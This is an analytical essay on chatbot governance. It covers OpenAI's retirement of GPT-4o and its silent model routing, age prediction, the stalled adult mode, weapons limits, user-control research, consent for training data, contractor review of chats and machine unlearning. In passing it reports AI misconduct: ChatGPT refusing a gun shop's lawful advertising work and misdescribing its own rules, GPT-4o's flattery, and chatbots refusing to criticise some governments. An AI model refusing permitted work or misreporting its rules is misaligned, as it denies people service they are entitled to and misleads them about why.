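A deployer who changes a setting affects one organisation, but OpenAI changed the model for hundreds of millions of people when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without advance notice. Some users had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*, attached users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI made its tone warmer.

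OpenAI also restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers. Users got the model back because a great many of them complained publicly at once, not through any formal procedure. Such pressure doesn't help someone with a need that few others share. Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o again.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it pointed them to the personality settings of its newer models. It justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. At ChatGPT's size, even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

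OpenAI had reasons to retire a model with a record of flattery, and providers can't run every old model for ever, but the suddenness of the retirement is harder to defend. Attachment grew in the British trial as people were about to lose their chatbot, so a sudden withdrawal is likely to be hardest on the users a provider should worry about most. Providers already treat business customers better. Anthropic has promised companies that build on its models at least 60 days' notice before it retires one, and there is no obvious reason why a person who talks to a chatbot every evening should get less.

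### Silent routing

In September 2025, subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o found that another model sometimes answered them. OpenAI had begun testing a router, software that checks each message and selects a model to answer it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router switches models when a conversation turns to "sensitive or emotional topics", and The Decoder reports that it can then send the message to GPT-5 or a stricter variant. The switch applies to one message at a time. OpenAI displayed no notice, so users learned of a switch only if they asked ChatGPT which model was answering.

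OpenAI had described this kind of routing earlier that month as a safeguard for people in acute distress. One user's technical tests suggested that it applied much more widely, including to harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona or awareness. A second variant appeared to handle requests that might be illegal. These findings come from outsiders testing a system that OpenAI was still adjusting, so they are weak evidence of how often the routing happened.

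Sending a suicidal person's message to the model best able to answer it is sensible, and it restricts the user less than a refusal would. The problem is that OpenAI switched models secretly. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner would get a different model for emotional messages, where that manner mattered most to them, and might conclude that GPT-4o itself had become colder. They also couldn't report a mistaken switch that they didn't know about. OpenAI could have kept the safeguard and added a line under the reply naming the model that wrote it.

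OpenAI has since extended the approach from single messages to whole conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually through subtle or changing cues. This could reveal risk when each message looks harmless on its own, but it also makes it harder for users to work out why the replies changed.

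### Age prediction and the adult mode

Since 20 January 2026, OpenAI has also estimated users' ages from how they use their accounts. SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*, a Czech report, explains that the company moves people into a restricted version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system predicts one. In August OpenAI relaunched this version as ChatGPT for Teens, mostly by repackaging existing features. It restricts graphic violence, romantic and sexual role play, and content that puts pressure on people about their looks.

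Some adults have complained that OpenAI put them in the teen version by mistake. They can switch by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. GPT-4o's users had no comparable remedy, but this one requires adults to hand over personal data to correct OpenAI's error. An adult without identity papers, or with good reason not to send a photograph of their face, may have to stay in the teen version. *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, argues against accepting such conflicts between safety and privacy as inevitable.

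Child-safety specialists cited in 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения* note that OpenAI has not published how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system took minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, some 12 million minors would get the adult version.

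Reducing that number means restricting more adults. With a billion weekly users, about 900 million would be adults, and each additional 1% of them mistaken for teenagers would mean asking another nine million people to prove their age. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company uses the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age. That is defensible while a misclassified adult only has to take a selfie, but it is one more reason to publish the error rates.

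Age prediction was supposed to bring adults fewer restrictions in return. In October 2025 Altman wrote that from December ChatGPT would allow verified adults more, including erotica, as part of a principle of treating "adult users like adults". HotNews.ro's *Versiunea „erotică” a ChatGPT a fost suspendată pe termen nedefinit la OpenAI* reports that in December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January a meeting between executives and the company's advisers on wellbeing grew tense, and one adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach". After further delays, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely.

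According to The Decoder, OpenAI delayed the adult mode because its advisory board had unanimously opposed it, investors thought the risk outweighed the reward, some staff doubted that it fitted the company's mission, and the age check wasn't accurate enough. OpenAI said it wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, Brazil, 2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions remained.

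Waiting for evidence is reasonable, since little is known about attachment to chatbots beyond a few weeks. But OpenAI still routes adult users' conversations between models, estimates their age and asks some of them for identification, while the setting that was meant to give them more freedom in return remains on hold. Users had no say in the decision to promise that setting or to delay it.

### The weapons limits of autumn 2026

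OpenAI gave better notice of its October limits on weapons information than of the other changes. It published the rules before applying them, and CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that they would begin to take effect over the following weeks. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, anyone can still ask how an attack affected its victims and their community, or how to recognise warning signs, though ChatGPT will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm attacks did. Engadget notes that teenagers can still get help with preventing or calming violence.

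Users cannot appeal against the limits themselves, since OpenAI accepts no reason for lifting them. The teenage limits also depend on an age estimate, and according to Constantin the system now keeps checking new signals after a person signs up. A 30-year-old hunter could find that ChatGPT no longer answers practical questions about his rifle, and he could correct the age estimate only after working out that it was the cause.

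A complaint from the same autumn describes losing a service without explanation. It comes from a newsletter in which Lee Williams campaigns for gun rights, and nobody appears to have checked it independently. Gennifer Hesseling, who runs a gun shop in Ohio with her husband, told Williams that she had used ChatGPT to write advertisements for over a year before it refused to help her promote some gold-plated pistols that the shop was about to stock. When she asked what had changed, it cited a restriction on arranging gun sales, including lawful ones by licensed dealers, apologised for its earlier help and couldn't give a date for the change.

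Williams suggests that OpenAI was responding to Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun-control group that published recommendations for AI companies on 28 September. His evidence is that OpenAI updated a policy the next day. The dates come from ChatGPT's answers, and by its account the updated policy covers product listings in ChatGPT's shopping feature, a different matter from advertising copy. ChatGPT also changed its answers, at one point withdrawing its earlier description of the rule because it was too broad. The Oversight Board's tests found that models can misdescribe the rules they follow, so the exchange can't establish that OpenAI changed anything that month, and ChatGPT may just have been inconsistent.

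Hesseling's basic complaint still stands. She was paying for a service that stopped doing a lawful job it used to do, and the only explanation available came from the chatbot, which does not reliably describe its own rules.

She could write to OpenAI's support team, as ChatGPT advised, but the formal appeals process is for a different situation. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that when the company acts against a user's content or activity, it "may notify" them with its reasons. A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through support, and the company "may reassess". Notification and reassessment are both at OpenAI's discretion. A person who objects to a new limit or a silent switch of model hasn't broken a rule, so OpenAI has made no decision about them that they could appeal.

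### Experiments in handing over control

Researchers have tried giving users a say before a filter blocks something, which would make some appeals unnecessary. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) addressed filters that suppress the language of marginalised groups, including reclaimed slurs. They replaced the filter's single threshold with two. The system showed replies that scored below 0.35 for toxicity and blocked those that scored 0.7 or more. For scores in between, users saw which phrases had raised the score and in which categories, such as insult or profanity, and chose whether to see the reply. Users who opted to see it were then asked whether to filter similar replies in future.

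Many of the errors that Hartmann and colleagues found would fall in the middle band. An ordinary filter would block a harmless sentence for containing the word "gay", but this one would ask the user first. The platform controls the upper threshold, so users can't opt out of its strictest limits.

Chien and colleagues tested the design on 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind, the company where most of the team worked, and analysed the results for 27. Each person had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with a language model called Chinchilla, one with the ordinary filter and one with the new design, in random order. Conversations triggered the ordinary filter 4.8 times on average and the new one 2.4 times. Participants chose to see every hidden reply they were offered. When asked about similar replies in future, they loosened the filter 68% of the time, kept it as it was 15%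 of the time and otherwise put off the decision. They rated the new design 66.8 out of 100 for usability, against 58.9 for the ordinary one.

But participants felt less in control with the new design, rating their ability to modify the chatbot's responses 0.81 points lower on a five-point agreement scale. The researchers suggest that being offered a choice raised expectations that the system did not meet. This fits participants' complaints, which included getting replies in Chinese when they wrote in English. They could choose whether to see Chinchilla's response, but they had no way to make it write a better one.

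The researchers describe this as a pilot study. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, and the team didn't ask about their backgrounds, so the study can't show what the design does for the communities it is meant to help. The researchers set the lower threshold at 0.35 so that the choice would come up often. With a more typical setting, people would see the choice less often and might notice little difference.

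*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, goes beyond what a filter hides and changes what the model is willing to write. The researchers train a model to follow a "safety config", a description in ordinary language of what is acceptable in a particular setting, placed in its instructions. A film studio's config might allow graphic descriptions of injuries and still forbid hate speech. Nobody has to retrain the model to change the rules. To measure success, the researchers give each reply a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, then multiply it by 1 if the config permits the reply and by −1 if it doesn't:

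score = average of (helpfulness × 1 or −1)

The measure heavily penalises detailed answers that the config forbids, rewards useful answers that it permits, and gives bare refusals a score of about zero. A model therefore cannot score well by refusing everything, which is an improvement on tests that count only harmful answers. However, only authorised people can edit the config. In most products that would mean the deployer, so the method moves control from the provider to the deployer but not to the user.

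Plenty of research does start with that person. Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, screened 1,781 papers and kept 60 that dealt with both trust and users' control and that involved real users. She sorted them into seven design paradigms, each with a main goal for the user:

- Accuracy controls in the interface let people check facts, for example through sources or confidence scores.
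- Assistance adapted to a workflow keeps experts in charge of their own tasks. One teaching tool gives students an outline of a program and leaves them to write the code.
- Explanations help people understand how the model produced an answer.
- Participatory designs teach people about language models and let them shape the model's behaviour.
- Interactive authoring lets people write and revise together with the model.
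- Style-based designs use the way a model phrases its answers to help people judge how far to trust them.
- Privacy tools let people control which personal data they expose.

Interactive authoring accounted for 13 of the papers, explanations for 12, and accuracy controls and privacy tools for four each. Belosevic and a second annotator assigned each paper to a single paradigm by discussion, so the counts are approximate, and other researchers might classify some papers differently.

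Her criticisms are more useful than the categories. Many designs require users to interpret confidence scores or audit a model for bias without teaching them how. One study she cites found that people made better decisions with Wikipedia than with the model's own explanations. Customisation usually lets users change surface features such as tone, but not the model's assumptions. She also warns that designs described as empowering can shift the work of checking and correcting onto users without the company taking on matching responsibility. Most of the seven goals concern a particular answer or task, and even a user who had mastered all of these tools would have had no say in the removal of GPT-4o.

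### When more control does harm

The case for withholding some control from users is clearest for children. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should put protection ahead of autonomy when a teenager is at risk, and Fox News reports that its limits for users aged 13 to 17 hold even if the user presents a request as fiction, history or education. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot to play a romantic partner may not see why that could hurt them, and Kirk's finding that warm chatbots increase attachment in adults gives no reason to expect children to be more resistant. Still, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers off AI until they are 18 would leave them less prepared for adult life. The weakness in OpenAI's approach is that the same rules cover everyone from 13 to 17. A 17-year-old needs frank information more than a child just out of primary school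 does, and can use it better.

Teenagers can choose whether to link their ChatGPT account to a parent's, which is an important control. Linking lets parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive certain alerts, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens amid youth safety concerns* reports that the teenager must first accept the parent's invitation. This protects a child with an abusive parent, but it also lets a child who most needs watching decline.

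Adults might want some of the same protections. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, complains that the company evidently knows how to make the adult version less harmful but hasn't done so. He calls the teen version an admission that the adult one is toxic, which doesn't follow, since a rule that suits a 14-year-old can be insulting to a 40-year-old. But he has found a gap, because the teen version is never supposed to imply that it has feelings, and a lonely adult might want that rule too. Letting adults choose it would give them more control without exposing anyone to new risk.

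Someone who is suicidal may switch off a protection that they would want at any other time. Providers could override everyone's settings, or they could let people decide in advance. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that takes the second approach by letting adult users choose a trusted contact. Safety settings could work in a similar way, with a stricter choice taking effect at once and a looser one only after a day or two. Most users would hardly notice the delay, and the decision would still be theirs.

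Neither approach helps when the danger is to somebody else. Users can accept risks to themselves, but a manager can't consent for a colleague they want profiled, and an attacker can't consent for the pupils at a school they are studying. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people bring up violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these uses from threats. If ChatGPT could do so reliably, OpenAI would not need limits that ignore a person's reason for asking. OpenAI already relaxes its teen restrictions for adults who prove their age, and it could offer historians and journalists a similar check. They too would then have to prove their identity, even to ask about events they could read about in a library.

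## Privacy policies and consent: whose words train the model

Many of the people whose words train a chatbot don't know that they are handing over personal data, unlike adults who send a selfie to prove their age. Some wrote on the web years before chatbots existed, and others typed into a chatbot without realising that the provider could reuse the conversation.

### What counts as consent

The best-known legal definition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. As Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?*, a person must take a clear action that shows agreement, and the agreement has to meet four conditions:

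- Informed: the person understands what the company will do with the data.
- Specific: the person agrees to this particular use, and separately to any other.
- Freely given: the person can say no without pressure or penalty.
- Revocable: the person can withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed.

A company can obey the law without meeting the conditions for consent, because the GDPR also allows other grounds for using personal data. One is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data it needs for its business if this doesn't seriously harm people's rights. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study of six American providers, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that every provider whose policies referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. The main American counterpart, the California Consumer Privacy Act, doesn't forbid collecting personal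 data, and it excludes most information that is already public.

### People who published on the web

The widower who wrote on a bereavement forum in 2012 meets none of the four conditions. Nobody told him that his post could be used to train a model, and he couldn't have refused or withdrawn later. He chose to post in public, and AI developers argue that reusing public material is fair and in the public interest. But he agreed only to let strangers read his post, and he couldn't have foreseen today's chatbots. King and colleagues report that five of the six providers acknowledge training on public web data, and that OpenAI and Meta state that this data may include personal information.

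Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, add that asking people's permission wouldn't fully solve the problem. A voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks can't foresee that a model might use the voice for a political endorsement. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. I think that goes too far, since authors also publish books without knowing who will quote them or why. A person can agree to an open-ended use if someone explains that it is open-ended, but nobody explained that to the widower.

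Since 1994, website owners have been able to object to crawling by placing a file called robots.txt on their site, listing the parts that automatic crawlers should leave alone. It began as a convention that crawlers could ignore. Many owners now use it to try to keep their content out of AI training, and King and colleagues cite *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, as evidence that openly available data was shrinking as more sites blocked crawlers.

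Robots.txt controls where a crawler may go, but it has no standard way to allow one use of the content and refuse another. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Sony AI, list newer proposals in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. The internet company Cloudflare's "content signals" let a site set separate permissions for training and for use in a chatbot's output. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adds a separate permission for search and can apply to a single page or item.

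A clearer signal helps only if crawlers obey it. Hutiri and colleagues cite studies that found crawlers ignoring robots.txt, checking it rarely, or posing as crawlers that face fewer restrictions. Compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. Another team found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and text.

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, the widower would have no say, because the forum's owner controls the file. If the owner wants the traffic or has sold access to the posts, the widower's wishes make no difference. Authors face a similar problem, because their work can appear on many sites they don't run.

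### Users whose chats become training data

A provider can ask for consent much more easily when a person has an account, because it can put a question on the screen before it reuses their conversation. Its policies on these conversations are therefore a fairer test of whether it wants consent.

King and colleagues examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. In May 2025 they collected each company's main privacy policy and the related documents it linked to. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected any policies shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This produced 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI. To label the documents, they used categories based on the California law and parts of the GDPR, and added some of their own for AI training.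 They did the labelling by hand because of the risk of errors from language models, and a second person reviewed each researcher's work.

They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The table combines their findings with the current terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. The rows for the other four companies describe policies from May 2025.

| Chatbot | Clear way to opt out of training | How long the provider keeps chats |
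|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | None stated | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | 30 days for people who opt out, up to five years for others |
| Google Gemini | Yes, though the study is inconsistent on how clear it is | 18 months by default, three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Meta AI | None stated | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | For a limited time |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the user deletes them |

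These findings describe what the companies allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they do. Many policies state only that a company "may" use chats, and King and colleagues assume that it does unless it explicitly says otherwise. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window. Their assumption is sensible for a user deciding what to type, but it doesn't prove that a given chat was used for training.

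The finding about children is weaker. King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google used the chats of 13-to-18-year-olds only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred the practice from policies that let teenagers open accounts without treating their chats differently, but their own table lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers. Anthropic bars under-18s but didn't check ages, and Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account manage the training setting, but the default is unchanged for all other teenagers.

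Some companies also train on people's activity outside their chatbots. Microsoft uses data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta uses posts, photos and captions from its social networks, though not private messages, so people who have never used its chatbot may have supplied training data for it.

Business customers get better terms because providers typically leave their chats out of training unless the organisation opts in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. A company's lawyers can negotiate, while individual users have to find the opt-out setting themselves. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", wording that the researchers think makes people feel selfish for refusing. The label is accurate in that better training data can help other users, but it leaves out the possibility that a stranger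 might read the conversation.

The default matters because most people never change it. Suppose one user in 20 changes the setting, whatever the default. With 900 million users, a provider would get chats from 855 million of them if it trained by default and from 45 million if it asked first, so neither figure would measure how many users want their chats used for training.

### What the ChatGPT switch leaves out

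A user who finds OpenAI's setting and turns it off might expect OpenAI to stop training on their conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance* list several exceptions:

- Only new conversations get the protection, and OpenAI makes no such promise about earlier ones.
- If the user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it.
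- OpenAI may use chats from its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity.
- Voice chats have a separate setting, and so does the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can collect from a programmer's files.
- For someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies only in that browser.

The rule on ratings is the hardest to defend. Someone who has opted out of training and presses thumbs-down because ChatGPT flattered them may release a long, private conversation, when they probably meant to comment on one reply. The rule could also affect people who are unwell, because Common Sense Media's testers saw ChatGPT ask a character with signs of psychosis to choose between two replies. OpenAI gives thumbs ratings as an example of feedback, and if it treats these choices the same way, one click could override an earlier opt-out. OpenAI could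 fix this by showing a short message before the rating is sent, with the option to send only the reply.

Deleting a chat gives more, but not complete, protection. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account and removed identifying details, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. It does not use temporary chats for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A temporary chat therefore protects privacy better than the main switch, but the user has to choose it before typing.

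### Anthropic before and after

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. It announced in August that it would change this policy. Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms, explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may now use people's chats unless they turn the setting off. Anthropic planned to apply the change from 28 September, but its record of policy changes shows that it moved the date to 8 October.

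The change also extended how long Anthropic keeps the data of users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. The limit stayed at 30 days for users who don't allow it, but the five-year period applies to any feedback a user sends. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, and it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

Opting out has limits here too. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if its systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may still use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. This is easier to justify than general training, because someone planning harm could otherwise opt out of helping to detect it. But the tests of safety filters found that flags are often wrong, so some harmless chats will be used too. MPG ONE, a company blog and so a weaker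 source, adds that turning the setting off doesn't remove data from training runs that have already started.

The episode undermines the argument that a provider can't build a good chatbot if it has to ask users before training on their conversations, since Anthropic had built and sold one while doing so. But a company that asks gets less data than its competitors, and each company has a reason to stop asking once the others don't. King and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to require every provider to ask.

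### Europe and the right to object

European law protects people more than American law does, but often by giving them a right to object rather than by requiring their consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest if they passed a case-by-case test. The developer must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh that purpose. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

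In May 2025, Meta began training on European adults' public posts and their questions to Meta AI, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offering them a form for objecting. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused that month, but in urgent proceedings, which don't settle the question permanently. In both Europe and the United States, Meta may use people's posts by default. Europeans who know about the form can refuse, but King and colleagues found no clear way for Americans to do so.

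Legitimate interest has limits. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs taken from the web without asking. King and colleagues report that European regulators barred it from doing business in the EU because people's rights outweighed its commercial interest. A chatbot that learns grammar from a forum post intrudes much less than a tool for identifying faces, so the case is a poor guide to how regulators will treat language models.

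The rules may also become looser. In November 2025, the EU proposed a Digital Omnibus to simplify its digital laws and change how companies obtain consent (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*).

### The people reading the chats

Users who consent to training may also be consenting to have people read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the technology news site 404 Media and based on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full, and judge the replies. This work is separate from the safety reviews that can lead to a ban or a referral to the police.

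Contractors pick tasks from a dashboard and read real users' prompts. They summarise what they think each user wants, then rate and criticise several replies that ChatGPT has generated. The dashboard doesn't give the user's name, but it sometimes includes a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, which can cover past requests and where they live. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

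OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Reviewers have instructions to escalate any they find, but by then they have read the details. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because a job, a town and a rare illness can together identify someone.

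According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of the investigation, a company called Mercor organises the review of ChatGPT conversations, and one reviewer in North America earned more than $50 an hour. The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI's filter earned far less. Anthropic confirmed that people also review real conversations with Claude, but only from users whose setting for improving its models is on, and only after it has removed account details such as email addresses. Under an opt-out policy, those users can include people who never changed the setting.

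Meta and Google also have people review users' chats. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that these chats included people's real names. King and colleagues add that reporters identified at least one person from the chats that Meta's contractors had shown them. Google's privacy notice warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

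OpenAI states on its help pages that outside service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. But almost nobody reads the notice, so it doesn't inform most users. One person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that they didn't think users knew this.

The purpose of the work makes the case harder to judge. The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT not to present itself as human and not to flatter people. Paid reviewers with written instructions are a sensible response to the GPT-4o episode, because they can mark down a reply that the user loved. OpenAI is therefore using private conversations to correct a harm to users, and it can do so because many people never noticed a default setting.

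Researchers can collect such feedback with consent. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited people who knew their judgements would be studied, and Jafari's psychiatrists wrote their own test messages. But invented messages may miss how a real crisis unfolds, and volunteers are unlikely to include many people in the middle of one. The conversations most useful for training a chatbot not to flatter delusions come from people who may be unable to consent at the time. A provider could ask them for consent weeks later, once they are well, though it would get fewer conversations.

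### Why trained models can't give the data back

Withdrawing consent is simple while a chat sits in a database, because the company can delete it. It becomes difficult after training, for a reason that lies in how training works. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training changes all of them a little at a time:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

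The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors on the current batch of text. It depends on both the batch and the current weights, which reflect every earlier batch. The widower's post therefore changes the weights once, and that change slightly alters every later step. Even if the provider had stored the exact change, subtracting it would not produce the model that would have existed without his post. The only sure way to get that model is to train again from the start without the post.

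Human feedback adds another stage of training, because a user's rating may help train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. The chatbot may then generate training text for its successor. Removing the rating from the original file does not change any of these models or the generated text.

Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as "machine unlearning". Pistilli and Trevelin describe one called SISA, which splits the training data into shards and trains a separate part of the system on each. If someone withdraws, the provider retrains only the part that used their data. With 20 shards, one request would mean repeating about 5% of the training. But if 100 people chosen at random withdraw, each shard has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing none of their data, so the provider would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. A provider with hundreds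 of millions of users could receive 100 requests in minutes. It could handle them in batches, much as France's data protection authority recommends that developers retrain periodically where the cost isn't disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, given the money and energy involved.

King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies (a photo service, a weight-loss company and a pharmacy chain) delete their algorithms as well as the personal data used to build them. None of the three was a developer of large language models. A regulator would hesitate much longer before ordering a company to delete a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

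Some providers try to contain the problem by training the model not to repeat personal data. That may protect the widower from a stranger who asks about him, and it is probably the most useful thing a provider can do for people already in the data. But it doesn't return anything to him, and attackers have repeatedly got round such protections. A more promising approach is to plan in advance for people to withdraw their data. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, that let data owners decide when their data is active in the model.

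One forum post has a tiny effect on a model trained on billions, so I think the loss probably matters little when the text is harmless and the model hasn't memorised it. That may be the case for most people. The loss does matter to someone whose address or diagnosis the model can reproduce, and a person has no reliable way of knowing which group they are in.

### Asking at more than one stage

If consent can't be undone after training, providers could ask for it again later, when someone wants to use the data. Hutiri and colleagues identify three stages at which people could give or refuse permission. At training, they decide whether their work helps to build the model. At inference, when the model answers a request, they decide whether it may draw on their work to do so. At dissemination, they decide where others may share the result.

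The proposal focuses on inference. A singer could allow students to imitate her style but forbid its use in advertising. Software agents would check each user's request against her conditions before the model generated anything, and would refuse any request she had not permitted. This would give her more control than a single choice about training, which covers every future use. It would also protect her style, which copyright usually doesn't.

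The method suits people whose names are attached to their work. A request for a song in a famous singer's style is easy to recognise, but a grieving user's request for comforting words doesn't mention the widower, even if his post helped to shape the reply. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an output to particular training data is technically difficult. Their case study is about music, where established systems record ownership, and Sony has a large music business that would benefit from such controls. The developer would still run the checks, so the singer would have to trust the company whose earlier behaviour she objected to.

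### Whether a group can consent for everyone

Kyi and colleagues argue that individual consent can't cover AI training. Nobody can track down everyone whose photograph or post is in a dataset. Much data concerns several people, so one person's agreement exposes others. People already face more consent requests than they can read, so they click whatever dismisses them.

They propose replacing it with consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that some countries use for difficult political questions. A regulator or a company would submit a request to use data for a stated purpose. Organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and select between 30 and 200 volunteers who reflected the population. Members would hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, deliberate, and then accept the request, reject it or attach conditions. A recommendation would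 need the support of at least 75%. A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

Kyi and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to buy images from social media platforms to train a model. The assembly that considers the request includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's photographs. A separate assembly of women and racialised people also meets. The members refuse, arguing that users who uploaded pictures years earlier couldn't have foreseen this use.

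The researchers wrote this outcome themselves, so it can't show how a real assembly would decide. Real assemblies tend to agree. In one study the researchers cite, 75% of proposals won the support of more than 90% of members. But no one has run an assembly of this kind on AI training, and its influence would depend on whether regulators enforced the result. The public exercises run by Anthropic and OpenAI left the final decision with the company.

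A deeper objection is that a vote isn't consent. If 80% of an assembly agrees to let companies train on forum posts, the widower may be among the other 20%. Kyi and colleagues also tell businesses that an assembly might let them collect more data than they get when individuals refuse. An assembly would therefore work better as a fair way to choose the default, with each person still free to refuse where possible. That would be better than letting the company that wants the data choose the default, as happens now.

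The argument that individual consent is impossible is strong for old web text but much weaker for chats, because any provider with a login screen could ask its users, as Anthropic did. A provider doesn't need an assembly to find out whether a particular user objects.

Users can agree to share their own words, but they can't consent for the people they describe. The mother who wrote about paracetamol also disclosed her child's age and medical emergency, and people tell chatbots about former partners, patients and colleagues every day. King and colleagues recommend that providers filter personal details out of chats by default, and found that only Microsoft explicitly committed to doing so. Filtering would help the child, whose name and phone number have no value in training. It would work less well for a colleague whose story is recognisable without a name, unless the provider left such conversations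 out of training altogether.

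## Published disclosures: what outsiders can inspect

People who can't have their words removed from a model may still want to know whether it was trained on them and what effect they had. Researchers trying to explain a chatbot's behaviour can face the same lack of information. The Oversight Board found that several chatbots refuse to criticise some governments far more often than others, but it couldn't say why, because the companies hold the records that would explain it.

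### What tracing a behaviour would take

If a chatbot refuses to write a limerick about the king of Thailand, an outsider would need five kinds of record to find the cause. Leading providers publish some of these much more readily than others.

| Record | What it could explain | What leading providers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Whether the model learned to link the subject with danger | General descriptions and, for many models, a summary that EU law requires |
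| Feedback data and annotators' instructions | Whether people rewarded refusals, and whether someone told them to | Occasional research datasets, such as Anthropic's from 2022, but little about current products |
| Behaviour specification | Whether the company wanted the refusal | Long documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, shorter statements from most others |
| Filter policies and thresholds | Whether a separate classifier stopped the answer | Broad categories and some sample policies, but seldom thresholds |
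| Enforcement records | How often the company acts against users, and how often it is wrong | Usage rules and some totals, but rarely error rates |

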